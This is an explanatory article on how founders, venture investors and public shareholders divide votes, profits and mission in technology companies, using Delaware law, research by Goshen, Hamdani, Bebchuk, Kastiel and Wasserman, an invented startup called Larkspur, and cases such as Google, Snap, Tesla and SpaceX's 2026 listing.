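# Founder control, investor rights and mission in technology companies

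## How votes, profits and purpose are divided in a company

Many technology companies state a purpose beyond profit. Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX to settle Mars, and OpenAI's founders set it up so that advanced artificial intelligence would benefit everyone. Such companies also need money, often a great deal, and usually raise it by selling shares. Each sale brings in owners who may care about the purpose, the return on their investment, or both. Whether the company keeps to its purpose depends partly on who has the legal power to choose its leaders, sell it and rewrite its founding documents.

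The rules for dividing votes, profits and purpose differ from place to place, and Delaware's matter most here. Venture-backed companies generally prefer to incorporate there, according to the NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model document from the trade association of American venture investors.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year, and vote on a few major decisions, such as mergers. The directors, acting together as the board, have the general power to run the company. In practice, the board appoints a chief executive and other executives to do the daily work, and can dismiss them.

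Shareholders have no direct way to fire a chief executive. If the board supports a chief executive they want removed, they have to replace the board. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* allows holders of a majority of the votes to remove a director without cause, with some exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause. If one class of shares has the right to elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

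A sale of the company by merger needs approval from the board and then from a majority of all outstanding votes. Shareholders can reject a merger the board proposes, but they cannot start one.

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. It sets out the classes of shares, the votes each class carries and the company's purpose. Most charters define the purpose broadly. The NVCA's model charter, for example, gives it as "any lawful act or activity". To change a charter, the board must propose the amendment and shareholders must approve it by a majority of the outstanding votes, so, as Open Casebook explains, neither can amend it without the other's consent.

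Directors also owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its stockholders rather than for themselves. Care means making informed decisions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the "business judgment rule," they will not second-guess a decision that unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A board may therefore give up profit this year to serve the company's purpose if it honestly believes that stockholders will gain in the end. It has much less freedom to do so if it openly accepts that they will lose.

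The law is stricter about deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Such a deal is safe from challenge if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, the other shareholders vote for it, or it is fair. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals unless it is fair. Since 2025, shareholders count as controllers in Delaware only if they have at least a third of the votes or a right to appoint most of the board. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that many founders who serve as chief executive have influence far beyond their votes, and so don't count as controllers under this test.

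### Votes without profits

A share normally carries both voting rights, which are the power to elect directors and approve major decisions, and cash-flow rights, which are the claim on profits and on the proceeds if the company is sold. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* sets a default of one vote per share, but a company's charter can provide for more, fewer or none. Companies with dual-class shares depart from the default, usually so that founders can sell most of the equity and still keep a majority of the votes.

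How little equity does a founder need? Suppose the founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder's votes are then proportional to *k* × *f*, and everyone else's to 1 − *f*. The founder has a majority when

*k* × *f* > 1 − *f*

Adding *f* to both sides gives (*k* + 1) × *f* > 1, and so

*f* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

With ten votes per founder share, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the equity, or 9.1%. With twenty votes the figure is just over 1/21, or 4.8%. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, check the first result with a company of 1,000 shares. A founder with 91 ten-vote shares casts 910 votes, and the public, with the other 909 shares, casts 909. That founder decides every ordinary shareholder vote while receiving about nine cents of each dollar that the company pays out. (For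 a ratio of five to one the article prints a threshold of 18.2%, but the formula gives 1/6, or 16.7%.)

Companies with dual-class shares most often give one class ten votes per share and the other class one. Among 122 American listed companies whose dual-class structures guaranteed someone control in 2017, Bebchuk and Kastiel found that 43% used this ten-to-one ratio, 8% used a higher one, and another 19% had shares with no votes. Lyft and Pinterest later listed with ratios of twenty to one. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold only non-voting shares to the public in 2017, which left its two founders with 89% of the votes though they held about 36% of the equity.

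A further 25% of the companies fixed control in the charter, so it does not depend on a ratio. The family behind the New York Times elects 70% of the directors with less than 11% of the equity. Ford's charter fixes the Ford family's share of the votes at 40%, although the family's equity had shrunk to 1.78% by early 2015.

Forty percent of the votes is often enough to control a company, because many small shareholders do not vote, or do not vote together. A speaker on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance said 30% of the shares is enough for effective control of a company with a single class of shares.

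### One company from founding to listing

Founders tend to lose control to venture investors in stages, and some regain it when the company goes public. They rarely start with special votes and keep them throughout. Larkspur, an invented company used here as an example, makes software that translates between doctors and patients. Its two founders say it exists so that nobody goes without care for lack of a common language.

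Venture investors buy preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks, including the right to be paid first if the company is sold. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) found that venture contracts are distinctive in allocating cash-flow rights, votes, board seats and other control rights separately. An investor with a fifth of the equity may therefore have half the board seats, or a veto.

The founders' stakes below follow the medians in *Founder Ownership Report 2026* and *Dynamic duos*, both by Carta, a firm that keeps share records for startups. The boards follow common patterns, and the remaining details are made up. For simplicity, every share counts as issued and voting, and the founders always vote together.

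| Stage | Founders' equity | Board | Who can replace the chief executive | Who can block a sale | Who can change the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 100% | 2 founders | Founders | Founders | Founders |
| Seed round | 56% | 2 founders, 1 investor | Founders | Founders; investors, by veto | Founders, if investors consent |
| Series A | 36% | 2 founders, 2 investors, 1 independent | Whichever side persuades the independent director | Investors, by veto; founders, with the independent director or the employees | No side alone |
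| Series C | 16% | 2 founders, 4 investors, 1 independent | Investors | Investors | Investors |
| Stock market listing | 13%, with 61% of votes | Elected by the founders' votes | Founders, through the board | Founders | Founders, through the board |

At the seed round, the investors gain vetoes, which lawyers call protective provisions. These typically cover matters such as closing the company down, enlarging the board or making a large acquisition (Startup Company Lawyer, *What are protective provisions*, 2007). Larkspur's also cover a sale and any change to the charter. Investors can use a veto to block an action but not to start one. Only the board can dismiss an executive or put the company up for sale, which is why *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) treats a majority of board seats as the measure of control.

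Ewens and Malenko traced the boards of 7,780 American startups. At the first financing, founders and other executives most often held the majority of seats (47% of companies). At the second, the most common arrangement (36%) was for neither side to have a majority and for an independent director to break ties. By the fourth, investors had the majority in 62%. Each side fears that the other will use control against it, so a neutral tie-breaker makes investors more willing to commit their money and founders their work. Consistent with this, such directors were more common where an investor had a record of replacing chief executives. However, the arrangement also means that an independent director can cast the deciding vote to remove a founder running Larkspur after its Series A.

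By Series C the investors have four of seven board seats and about two thirds of the votes, so they can dismiss the chief executive, sell Larkspur or rewrite its purpose without the support of the founders or anyone else. Investors often gain control this way, but not always. They controlled 60% of boards after the second round among startups that first raised money in 2003, compared with about 25% among those that first raised money in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link the change to a growing supply of capital, which let founders bargain harder.

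The listing shifts control from the investors to the founders. Suppose Larkspur has 100 million shares, 16 million of them the founders', and issues 20 million more to the public. The investors' preferred stock converts to common stock, which ends their vetoes and reserved board seats. A new charter gives each founder share ten votes. The founders then have 160 million votes and everyone else has 104 million, so the founders hold 61% of the votes with 13.3% of the equity. They could sell 5 million shares and still have a majority of the votes.

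The investors had enough votes at Series C to refuse this arrangement. They agree to it because the founders are in demand and will not list on other terms. If the investors had insisted on ten votes for every share that existed before the listing, including the employees' shares, the founders would have started with only 16% of the votes. Even then, the founders' share would rise as other holders sell on the market, provided that high-vote shares drop to one vote when sold, as they usually do.

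Now that the founders are back in power, nobody can force them to abandon Larkspur's purpose or stop them from abandoning it.

### Where a mission can sit

So far Larkspur's purpose is only a slogan on its website. It may attract staff and customers, and dropping it may embarrass the company, but the board can quickly remove it.

A contract is more binding. If Larkspur promises a charity free use of its software for ten years, the charity can sue to enforce the promise. The charity can also release Larkspur from the promise, perhaps for a payment, and patients who are not parties to the contract generally have no say. Contracts can also require a particular shareholder's consent to major company decisions. Delaware's judges resisted this. Vice Chancellor Laster held that market practice must give way to the statute that puts the board in charge, and another opinion from the Delaware Courts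 found that a founder's contractual right to approve major transactions in advance broke the same rule. The legislature has since overridden that objection, and the Delaware Code now permits companies to make governance contracts with current or prospective shareholders.

A charter clause binds the company itself. Larkspur could replace "any lawful act or activity" with a narrower purpose, or become a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public benefit alongside returns. Whoever has the votes to amend the clause decides how long it lasts. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, a charter can require more than a simple majority to change a clause, and removing that requirement then takes the same larger vote.

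A merger can still get around a special vote on charter changes, because the merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*. Business Law Today warns investors that their vetoes over charter changes may fail if they omit the phrase "including by merger or otherwise". A mission clause that depends on a special vote needs the same wording.

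The remaining way to protect a company's purpose is to have a separate body appoint directors. Larkspur could issue a special class of share to a charity or trust, with the right to elect three of its five directors. Ordinary shareholders could not remove those directors without cause, and an amendment that weakened the special share would need its holder's consent, again subject to the merger problem. Unlike a charter clause, directors can respond to events that nobody foresaw when the charter was written, including by dismissing a chief executive. However, the protection then depends on the directors' judgment and independence, and on who chooses them.

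There are four competing views on who should have the final say. One is that founders should keep control, because they may see value in a plan that outsiders cannot yet judge, which Goshen and Hamdani call an "idiosyncratic vision". Bebchuk and Kastiel argue instead that founders should answer to outside shareholders, because a person with most of the votes and little of the equity can make choices at other shareholders' expense. A third view is that the purpose should be written into the company's legal form, so that it binds both founders and investors. The fourth is that any internal structure is unlikely to last, because a company that needs new capital will eventually accept the terms of those who supply it.

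## The case for leaving control with founders

People who favour founder control argue that investors who can dismiss a founder may end a good project because they cannot yet tell it from a bad one. A new business idea usually takes years to work, and for much of that time it can look the same as an idea that never will.

### Value that investors cannot verify

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) gives the fullest version of this argument. The usual explanation for why founders insist on control was private benefits of control, meaning gains from control that other shareholders do not share, such as favourable deals with the founder's other companies. Goshen and Hamdani, both law professors, argue that an honest founder would want control too, simply to carry out a plan. They call the value that a founder privately attaches to the plan "idiosyncratic vision".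 The plan need not involve an invention. One of their examples is a person who opens a shoe shop on a street that already has ten because she sincerely believes she can do better than the others.

Outsiders cannot verify what a founder's plan is worth, but if it succeeds, every shareholder profits in proportion to their shares. The founder often cannot persuade them by explaining the plan, because competitors might copy the details or because the founder may have little to offer except experience and conviction. Even people with the same facts can disagree. Economists were slow to accept this, because in standard theory rational people with the same information reach the same view. Goshen and Hamdani quote the economist Patrick Bolton, who had built a model in which founders and financiers held different beliefs. Colleagues almost unanimously advised against it, so Bolton and a co-author,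 partly for convenience in modelling, made the less flattering assumption that founders get private benefits from control.

The disagreement matters most after a setback. Suppose that Larkspur, the invented translation company, is a year late with its software and needs another $20 million. If the software works, the company will be worth $200 million, and if it fails, nothing. With a chance of success *p*, a value *V* and a cost *C*, it makes sense to continue when

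*p* × *V* > *C*

In this example, continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. The founders put the chance at 30% and want to continue, while the investors put it at 5% and want to stop. Whenever the break-even chance falls between the two estimates, the outcome depends on who has control. Investors can want to stop without being greedy or impatient, because they have seen a missed deadline, don't know whether to blame bad luck or a weak founder, and know that the founder of a failing company would also ask for more money.

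Investors controlled Henry Ford's first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company, and closed it after he kept perfecting the design when they wanted cars to sell. At his second, the Henry Ford Company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the most successful American businesses.

It is unclear whether the investors acted too early, because Leland renamed the second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car that Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani accept this, and say the story shows how much founders value control, not that they are always right. If Larkspur's investors have the better estimate, founder control wastes $20 million. Goshen and Hamdani's case requires only that many founders have such plans and that some of them succeed. That is a good reason for the law to permit founder control,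 but an investor cannot use it to determine whether a particular company will do better under it.

Goshen and Hamdani prefer a founder who holds a majority of ordinary shares, with one vote each, to the dual-class structure that Google and Facebook adopted. They rate dual-class companies high on the founder's freedom to pursue a vision, but also high on the risk of mismanagement and self-dealing. A founder with a majority of ordinary shares has the same freedom but more money at stake. A controller who diverts a dollar from the company takes 20 cents of it from other shareholders if she owns 80% of the equity, and 80 cents if she owns 20%. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that a founder who cannot afford half of a very large company may offer investors a choice between dual-class shares and no shares at all, and that investors with enough faith in the founder may accept the dual-class shares.

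### What Google and Snap told investors

Google made this argument publicly when it listed in 2004. In its *Founders' IPO Letter*, cofounder Larry Page wrote that outside pressure too often leads companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts. Google would plan over three to five years, give no earnings guidance and fund speculative projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. To protect this approach, Google sold shares with one vote each, while many existing shareholders held shares with ten. Page, his cofounder Sergey Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have 37.6% of the votes, and all executives and directors together 61.4%. Page told buyers that they would have little influence over strategy and that the founders' control would probably grow as shares changed hands.

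Page also argued, as Goshen and Hamdani do not, that the dual-class structure would help Google meet "a responsibility to the world". He wrote that Google had this responsibility because a well-functioning society needs free and unbiased access to good information. His models were newspaper companies such as the New York Times, whose dual-class shares, he said, had let them concentrate on serious news when profits fluctuated. He expected no lasting conflict with shareholders, since a company that did good things for the world would serve them better in the long term. If he was right, control that protected long-term profit would also protect the public. He did warn that the long-term focus might be the wrong business strategy, which is a risk to shareholders. Users face a different risk, that the founders might one day find a profitable course that serves users badly.

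In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, Page and Brin again said that the aim of the structure was freedom to focus on the long term. Their main example, quoted by Goshen and Hamdani, was the Android phone system. It took over three years to reach its first handset and another three to reach critical mass. This is a fair illustration of patience, though the founders chose it as an example after Android had succeeded. It does not show that patience requires extra votes, since Apple developed the iPhone in the same period with one vote per share.

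Google's success made other founders' demands for control easier to accept. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) describes Google's listing as "market validation" for founders who wanted to keep control with much less than half of the equity.

Snap went further when it sold non-voting shares in 2017. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2017) said that the founders, Evan Spiegel and Robert Murphy, would keep their ten votes per share even if the company dismissed them. If one founder died, his shares would keep their ten votes for nine months, and the other founder would normally cast them. Snap said the arrangement would support innovation and the risk-taking it requires, put long-term goals ahead of short-term results, and discourage takeovers. Unlike Page, it did not present founder control as a way to meet a duty to the public.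 Snap asked investors for this trust after losing $514.6 million on revenue of $404.5 million the previous year.

Snap's terms did protect the other half of Goshen and Hamdani's bargain, the equal division of gains. Public shareholders would get a separate vote on any dividend or sale of the company that treated them worse than the founders, so they could block an openly unequal payout, though they could not stop the founders from launching a foolish product.

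As with Ford, an earlier experience may have shaped what Spiegel asked for. Fortune (2017) reported that he was believed to have tightened his hold on the company after its earliest investor imposed restrictions on later funding rounds. The Los Angeles Times (2017) pointed out that other companies had given such permanent influence only to more proven leaders. Investors bought the shares anyway, and defenders of founder control can fairly reply that they did so voluntarily and knew the terms. That answers a complaint from shareholders, but not one from the company's users or the wider public, who never agreed to those terms.

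### Rich or king

Goshen and Hamdani assume that founders value control only for its effect on their returns. Noam Wasserman, a business professor, has studied founders who seem to want it for its own sake. Wasserman (2008) argues in *The founder's dilemma* that most founders must choose between being "rich" and being "king". Those who give up more equity to attract co-founders, staff and investors build more valuable companies, but often lose the top job. Among 212 American startups from the late 1990s and early 2000s, he found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old. Fewer than a quarter led their company's stock market listing.

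*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017), a larger study, measured this trade-off using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-sciences startups, collected between 2005 and 2012. Wasserman scored founders' control of each company, giving one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. A founder was still chief executive in 49% of the companies, and insiders had a board majority in 21%. He compared these scores with each company's valuation at its latest funding round, excluding the new money.

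Richer or better-run companies might differ from others in many ways, so the main analysis compared each company that had answered more than once with itself at other times. This removes the effect of anything about a company that stays the same. Wasserman also adjusted for the company's age, executives and sources of finance. He reports that each extra point of founder control reduced the valuation by 17.1%, or by 22.0% in an analysis of all the companies, but he converted the results in the wrong direction. A company without the extra point was worth 17.1% more than one with it, so the reduction was 14.6%. The second figure should be 18.0%. He found no significant effect in companies aged two or less, and a clear one from the third year on. The pattern was similar whether or not the industry needed a lot of capital.

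Wasserman argues that a founder's skills suit the first stage of a company better than later ones. His example is Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology and gave investors three of its five board seats. The board replaced him with a more experienced manager, who sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admits he could not have done as well, but he regretted the decisions that cost him the job. At his next company, New Relic, he paid the early costs himself for as long as he could and made sure to keep control of the board and the top job.

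These results count against founder control, but they don't refute Goshen and Hamdani. A valuation is the price investors agree to pay, so if they cannot see the value in a founder's plan, they will underprice companies where the founder is free to pursue it. That underpricing would appear in the study as lost value. Cause may also run the other way, as Wasserman acknowledges, because a company that starts to look promising attracts stronger investors, who then ask for board seats. He also measured the value of companies rather than founders' stakes, so the study does not show that founders who gave up control became richer.

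A founder who accepts a lower valuation to stay in charge may be protecting a mission or may just like being the boss, so that choice is weak evidence of commitment to anything beyond control. Wasserman recorded what founders decided and left their motives to future research.

### Influence without a majority at Tesla

Some founders can get much of what they want without enough voting power to win shareholder votes alone. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) traces this power to a widespread belief that a particular chief executive is uniquely valuable to the company. Directors who believe this will concede a lot to keep that person, even if they are free to refuse.

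Elon Musk's position at Tesla, the electric car maker, is the clearest case. Tesla has one class of shares with one vote each, and Musk, whom it recognises as a co-founder, has never had a majority. In 2018, when he held 21.9%, the board and the other shareholders approved an award of share options worth up to $55.8 billion. The award had twelve steps, each tied to Tesla's market value and to its sales or profits. To earn all of it, Musk had to raise the company's value to $650 billion, roughly ten times what it was then. Tesla had met every target by 2023.

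Richard Tornetta, a shareholder with nine shares, sued. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the award. She found that Musk had effectively controlled the decision despite his minority stake, because of his standing at Tesla and his close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him. Tesla had also misled shareholders about those directors' independence. She doubted that Musk needed the award to stay motivated, since his existing shares gained more than $10 billion for every $50 billion added to Tesla's value.

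Shareholders approved the award again in June 2024, and McCormick again refused to allow it. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, holding that cancellation was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The court did not decide whether he had controlled the deal. CLS Blue Sky Blog says Delaware courts treat such founders inconsistently, sometimes deferring to them and sometimes stretching the definition of control to cover them. Under the one-third threshold that Delaware adopted in 2025, a 21.9% stake would be too small to make Musk a controller. By then, Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas.

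During the case, Musk asked for more votes. His stake had fallen to about 13% after he sold shares to buy Twitter. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in artificial intelligence and robotics without about 25% of the votes, which he said would give him influence but still let other shareholders overrule him. If he didn't get them, he said, he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. He could plausibly do so, as he had founded a separate AI company, xAI, the year before.

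In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a new award to Musk of up to about 424 million shares, enough to bring him to roughly the 25% he had asked for. To earn all of them he must raise Tesla's value to $8.5 trillion and meet targets that include delivering a million robots. He can vote the shares once he earns them, years before he can sell them. Because the award offered him both wealth and control, Musk largely avoided the choice between them that Wasserman describes.

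Musk said he wanted control because he did not want to build a powerful technology and then lose his influence over how the company used it, which fits the case for founder control. His threat to take part of his vision to another company, in which Tesla's shareholders might own nothing, fits less well, because Goshen and Hamdani defend founders who will share the gains from their vision with every shareholder.

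### Whether the aim is good, and stays good

As Larkspur's listing showed, control protects a founder's aim from other people, but the founder can still abandon it. Anyone who argues that founder control protects the public must also argue that the aim is good and that the founder will keep to it.

Goshen and Hamdani do not try to supply that premise. The founder they describe seeks higher profits for all shareholders. They classify satisfaction, pride, fame and political power as private benefits, because only the founder enjoys them. Their defence of founder control therefore largely excludes a founder who gives up profit to settle Mars or make a technology safer, however admirable the goal. Their argument is also hard to apply to a mission. They would leave founders in charge because outsiders cannot see what the founder sees in a plan, but those outsiders will also struggle to tell whether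 the founder is still committed to the mission.

Defenders have three answers, one of which is that founders need to protect their reputations. A founder who breaks public promises may lose staff, customers and future investors, and Page's talk of responsibility gave Google's employees a standard to hold him to. This restraint is strongest while the founder still needs those people and they can see what the company is doing. It weakens once the company can pay for its own growth, which is also when a founder with permanent voting control has least to fear from shareholders.

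Another answer is that founders have their own fortunes at stake. According to research that Goshen and Hamdani cite, insiders at American dual-class companies hold 40% of the equity on average. A typical hired chief executive holds far less. Founders can reduce their stake, however. The pension fund LACERA (2017) complained to Snap that the company's founders, who then owned about 44% of the shares, could sell shares and keep control. Under Snap's terms, each founder could part with up to 70% of his ten-vote shares before the rest lost their extra votes.

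More importantly, equity gives a founder a financial reason to protect the company's value, but not its mission. If a founder with 40% of the equity gives up $100 million of profit for the sake of the mission, the founder bears $40 million of the loss. A founder with 5% bears only $5 million, and other shareholders bear the rest. The large stake that reassures investors therefore makes it more expensive for the founder to put the mission ahead of profit.

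The last answer is that hired managers may be worse. They usually own little of the company and may leave before a long project pays off. Goshen and Hamdani cite Ladika and Sautner, who found that companies invested less when executives' performance pay had a shorter time frame. They also cite Villalonga and Amit, who found that family ownership raised a company's value for all shareholders only while the founder was still active, either as chief executive or as chairman with a hired chief executive. This is the best evidence of the three for keeping founders involved, although it measures financial value, not faithfulness to a purpose. It also doesn't support letting founders keep their votes after they stop working at the company, as Snap does.

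## The case for making founders answer to outside shareholders

A founder can remain in charge after ceasing to be the right person for the job. Bebchuk and Kastiel, both law professors, doubt that dual-class shares are a good idea even when a company first lists, but accept that reasonable people disagree. They therefore concentrate on extra votes that never expire and extra votes for a founder who has sold most of the equity, two arrangements that even a believer in founders should dislike.

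### Why a founder's advantage may fade

Investors who accept a founder's extra votes at the listing are betting on that person's skill in a particular market. Twenty years later the founder may have lost interest, or the company may be in a different business. Shareholders could replace the founder if each share had one vote, but with permanent dual-class shares they can only sell, probably at a price that already reflects the problem. Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude that the benefits of extra votes tend to shrink after a listing while the drawbacks tend to grow, and they cite later studies of company valuations in support.

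Some founders keep their advantage for a very long time, but founders with that record hardly need special votes, because shareholders would be foolish to vote them out. Warren Buffett ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway for about sixty years. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian (2026) counts him and Alphabet's founders among the controllers who funded decade-long bets that paid off, though he adds that many others entrenched failure. Extra votes matter most to a founder whose plan looks like a failure, and shareholders then can't tell Goshen and Hamdani's visionary from an ordinary bad manager.

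### What a small stake does to incentives

In a company that no single shareholder controls, executives who do badly risk dismissal or a takeover. A majority owner who runs her company faces neither risk, but she bears more than half of any loss she causes. A founder with most of the votes and 5% of the equity is just as secure and bears only 5% of the loss, so she has less reason to be careful than either.

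Suppose that such a founder is considering a decision that would cut the company's value by $1 billion. Her own share of the loss is $50 million. If the decision also brings her a private benefit worth more than $50 million, she comes out ahead, while the other shareholders lose $950 million. In general, a founder with a fraction *f* of the equity gains from a decision that costs the company *L* and brings her a private benefit *B* when

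*B* > *f* × *L*

The decision is wasteful overall whenever *B* is less than *L*. A founder who owned the whole company would never make such a decision, because she would bear all of *L*. The smaller her stake, the less of *L* she bears, and the more of these decisions would leave her better off.

| Founder's equity | Founder's share of a $1 billion loss | Company loss that $1 of private benefit can justify |
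|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 million | $2 |
| 20% | $200 million | $5 |
| 10% | $100 million | $10 |
| 5% | $50 million | $20 |
| 2.8% | $28 million | $36 |

The figure in the last column rises slowly at first and then steeply. A founder who sells down from 50% to 40% raises it by 50 cents, but one who goes from 10% to 5% doubles it. For this reason Bebchuk and Kastiel single out controllers with less than 15% of the equity, and worry more about those with less than 10% or 5%.

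A founder can take private benefits without breaking the law. She may turn down a good takeover offer because she would lose her job, buy other companies because she enjoys running a bigger one, or send a promising project to another business she owns. She may also keep her extra votes to protect these benefits. If giving up the votes would add $1 billion to the company's value, a founder who owns 5% of the company would gain $50 million, and she will refuse if control is worth more to her than that. Investors therefore can't count on founders to give up their extra votes once the arrangement has stopped working.

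Founders can also use their voting control to let themselves sell or give away more shares without losing that control. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg needed at least 12.8% of Facebook's equity to keep a majority of the votes. He used that majority to approve a new class of non-voting shares, which would have let him keep control with about 4.3%. He said he wanted to give most of his shares to philanthropy, which is admirable, but this would have reduced his stake in Facebook as much as selling the shares and spending the money on himself. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that Snap's founders, Spiegel and Murphy, could keep control with 2.8% of the equity between them, a figure that Snap did not give to the people buying its shares.

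Controllers can also lose other people's money through bad judgment. Travis Kalanick and two others controlled Uber through shares with ten votes each when Kalanick hired key people from Google's self-driving car programme. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Dual Class Dilemma*, Uber's directors failed to look into evidence that these hires had brought Google's designs with them. Uber later settled with Google by giving it shares valued at $245 million. Boards of companies without a controller also approve terrible deals, so the case doesn't prove much by itself. But shareholders in those companies can vote the directors out.

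### Spending shareholders' money on a mission

The private benefit in this calculation can be noble. A founder who owns 5% of a company might be willing to pay $60 million of her own money to see people living on Mars. If a Mars programme would lose the company $1 billion, her share of the loss would be $50 million. That is less than she is willing to pay, so she would go ahead, and the other shareholders would bear the remaining $950 million.

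Her decision does not depend on what the programme is worth to everyone else, which might be $10 billion or nothing. A small stake gives a founder as much additional freedom to pursue a bad mission or a hobby as it does to pursue a good mission.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that the other shareholders might not mind. The traditional view, which Milton Friedman made famous, is that a company should make as much money as it legally can and let its shareholders give to good causes if they wish. Hart and Zingales accept this where shareholders can do the same good with the money themselves. For example, if Larkspur gives $10 million to a hospital, its shareholders could have done the same with a $10 million dividend.

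Friedman's division of labour fails when a company can prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. Suppose Larkspur could earn $10 million by selling recordings of patients talking to their doctors. No donation could make the recordings private again after the sale. Shareholders who care about patients would be better off if Larkspur did not sell the recordings, even though their shares would be worth less. Hart and Zingales conclude that managers should serve what their shareholders want, including what they want for other people, and that shareholders should vote on such questions.

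Voting for a generous policy costs each shareholder fairly little. If refusing to sell the recordings would lower Larkspur's value by 1%, a person with $1,000 of shares loses $10, and many people would accept that. Each voter has a small stake, like the founder with 5%, but now the people who bear the cost make the decision. But if a bidder who plans to sell the recordings offers a high price for Larkspur, each small shareholder may take the money, reasoning that her own decision won't affect the outcome. The bidder can then win even if most shareholders would have voted against the plan. Hart and Zingales call this kind of pressure "amoral drift".

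One problem with their proposal is that shareholders disagree about what is good, and the majority can make the rest pay for causes they dislike. Most people also own shares through pension or investment funds, whose managers cast the votes and usually have a legal duty to put returns first. Votes also depend on wealth, so a billionaire has far more say over the recordings than the patients, who may own no shares. People who think elected governments should settle such questions will not find a shareholder vote much better than a founder's decision.

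Even so, Hart and Zingales offer a useful test for a founder with a mission. If shareholders share the mission, they can vote for it. A founder who needs extra votes to pursue it either sees its value before the shareholders do or is spending their money on something they don't want.

### SpaceX goes public

SpaceX listed in June 2026 with a mission that no ordinary investor would choose for the returns. In its prospectus, quoted in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (Ervine, 2026), the company said it would make life "multiplanetary" and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". It also warned investors that its plans for the Moon and Mars might never make a profit. The company sold 638.9 million shares at $135 each, for about $86 billion (SpaceX, *Form 8-K*, 2026).

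The public bought SpaceX's Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes each, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. SpaceX can also issue Class C shares, which have no votes, so it could raise more money without reducing anyone's voting power.

SpaceX's final prospectus put Musk's share of the votes at 82.4% after the sale, or 82.3% if the banks running it used their full option to buy extra shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The banks did use it in full. The ownership table in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the prospectus, shows his share falling from 85.1% before the sale to 84.4% after it, but it includes 350 million shares that he only had an option to buy. On either measure, Musk kept almost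 all of his control after the largest share sale in history.

His equity is much smaller. The share counts in the same table imply that his stake fell from about 48% of the company to 46%, or from 42% to 40% excluding award shares he has not yet earned.

Musk has further protection that does not depend on his total votes:

- **Removal.** The board cannot remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman without a majority of the Class B votes. He holds more than 90% of the Class B shares, so in practice only Musk can dismiss Musk.
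- **Board seats.** Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as a single Class B share exists. On a board of eight, that is five seats.
- **Business opportunities.** Musk may compete with SpaceX, and he may take most business opportunities to his other companies without offering them to SpaceX first.

The right to elect 51% of the board adds little while Musk has 82% of all the votes, but it would matter if he sold shares. He agreed to keep his shares for 366 days after the offering, and after that he may sell as many as he likes. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, so he would keep the board majority as long as he had more Class B shares than all other holders combined. The others had fewer than 500 million at the time of the listing. If they kept theirs, Musk could keep the majority with about the same number, which is less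 than 4% of SpaceX's equity.

Musk can already vote 1.3 billion Class B award shares that he will fully own only if SpaceX meets certain goals. As long as he keeps the award, he could sell every share he owns outright and still choose most of the board.

For now, Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about small stakes hardly applies to SpaceX. Musk owns about 40% of the equity, so he bears about $400 million of every $1 billion the company loses. But the worry could become relevant, because his stake can fall a long way before his control weakens.

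Musk's share award, however, gives him a reason to spend on Mars that other shareholders lack. Ervine reports that a billion of the shares depend on both a permanent Mars colony of a million people and targets for SpaceX's market value. These shares would be worth $135 billion at the listing price, and they tie Musk's fortune to the mission far more closely than ordinary shares do. If the colony lowered SpaceX's value by $100 billion, Musk would bear roughly $40 billion of the loss but could still gain much more than that from the award. The market-value targets protect other shareholders to some extent, since he would not receive these shares if the colony ruined the company.

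### Taking SpaceX to court

Shareholders who can't outvote a controller can normally still sue. If directors harm a company and the board won't act, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Richard Tornetta challenged Musk's pay at Tesla with only nine shares. At SpaceX, a shareholder or group needs 3% of all the shares to bring one, a stake SpaceX valued at about $53 billion. Even a large pension fund would struggle to reach that threshold alone.

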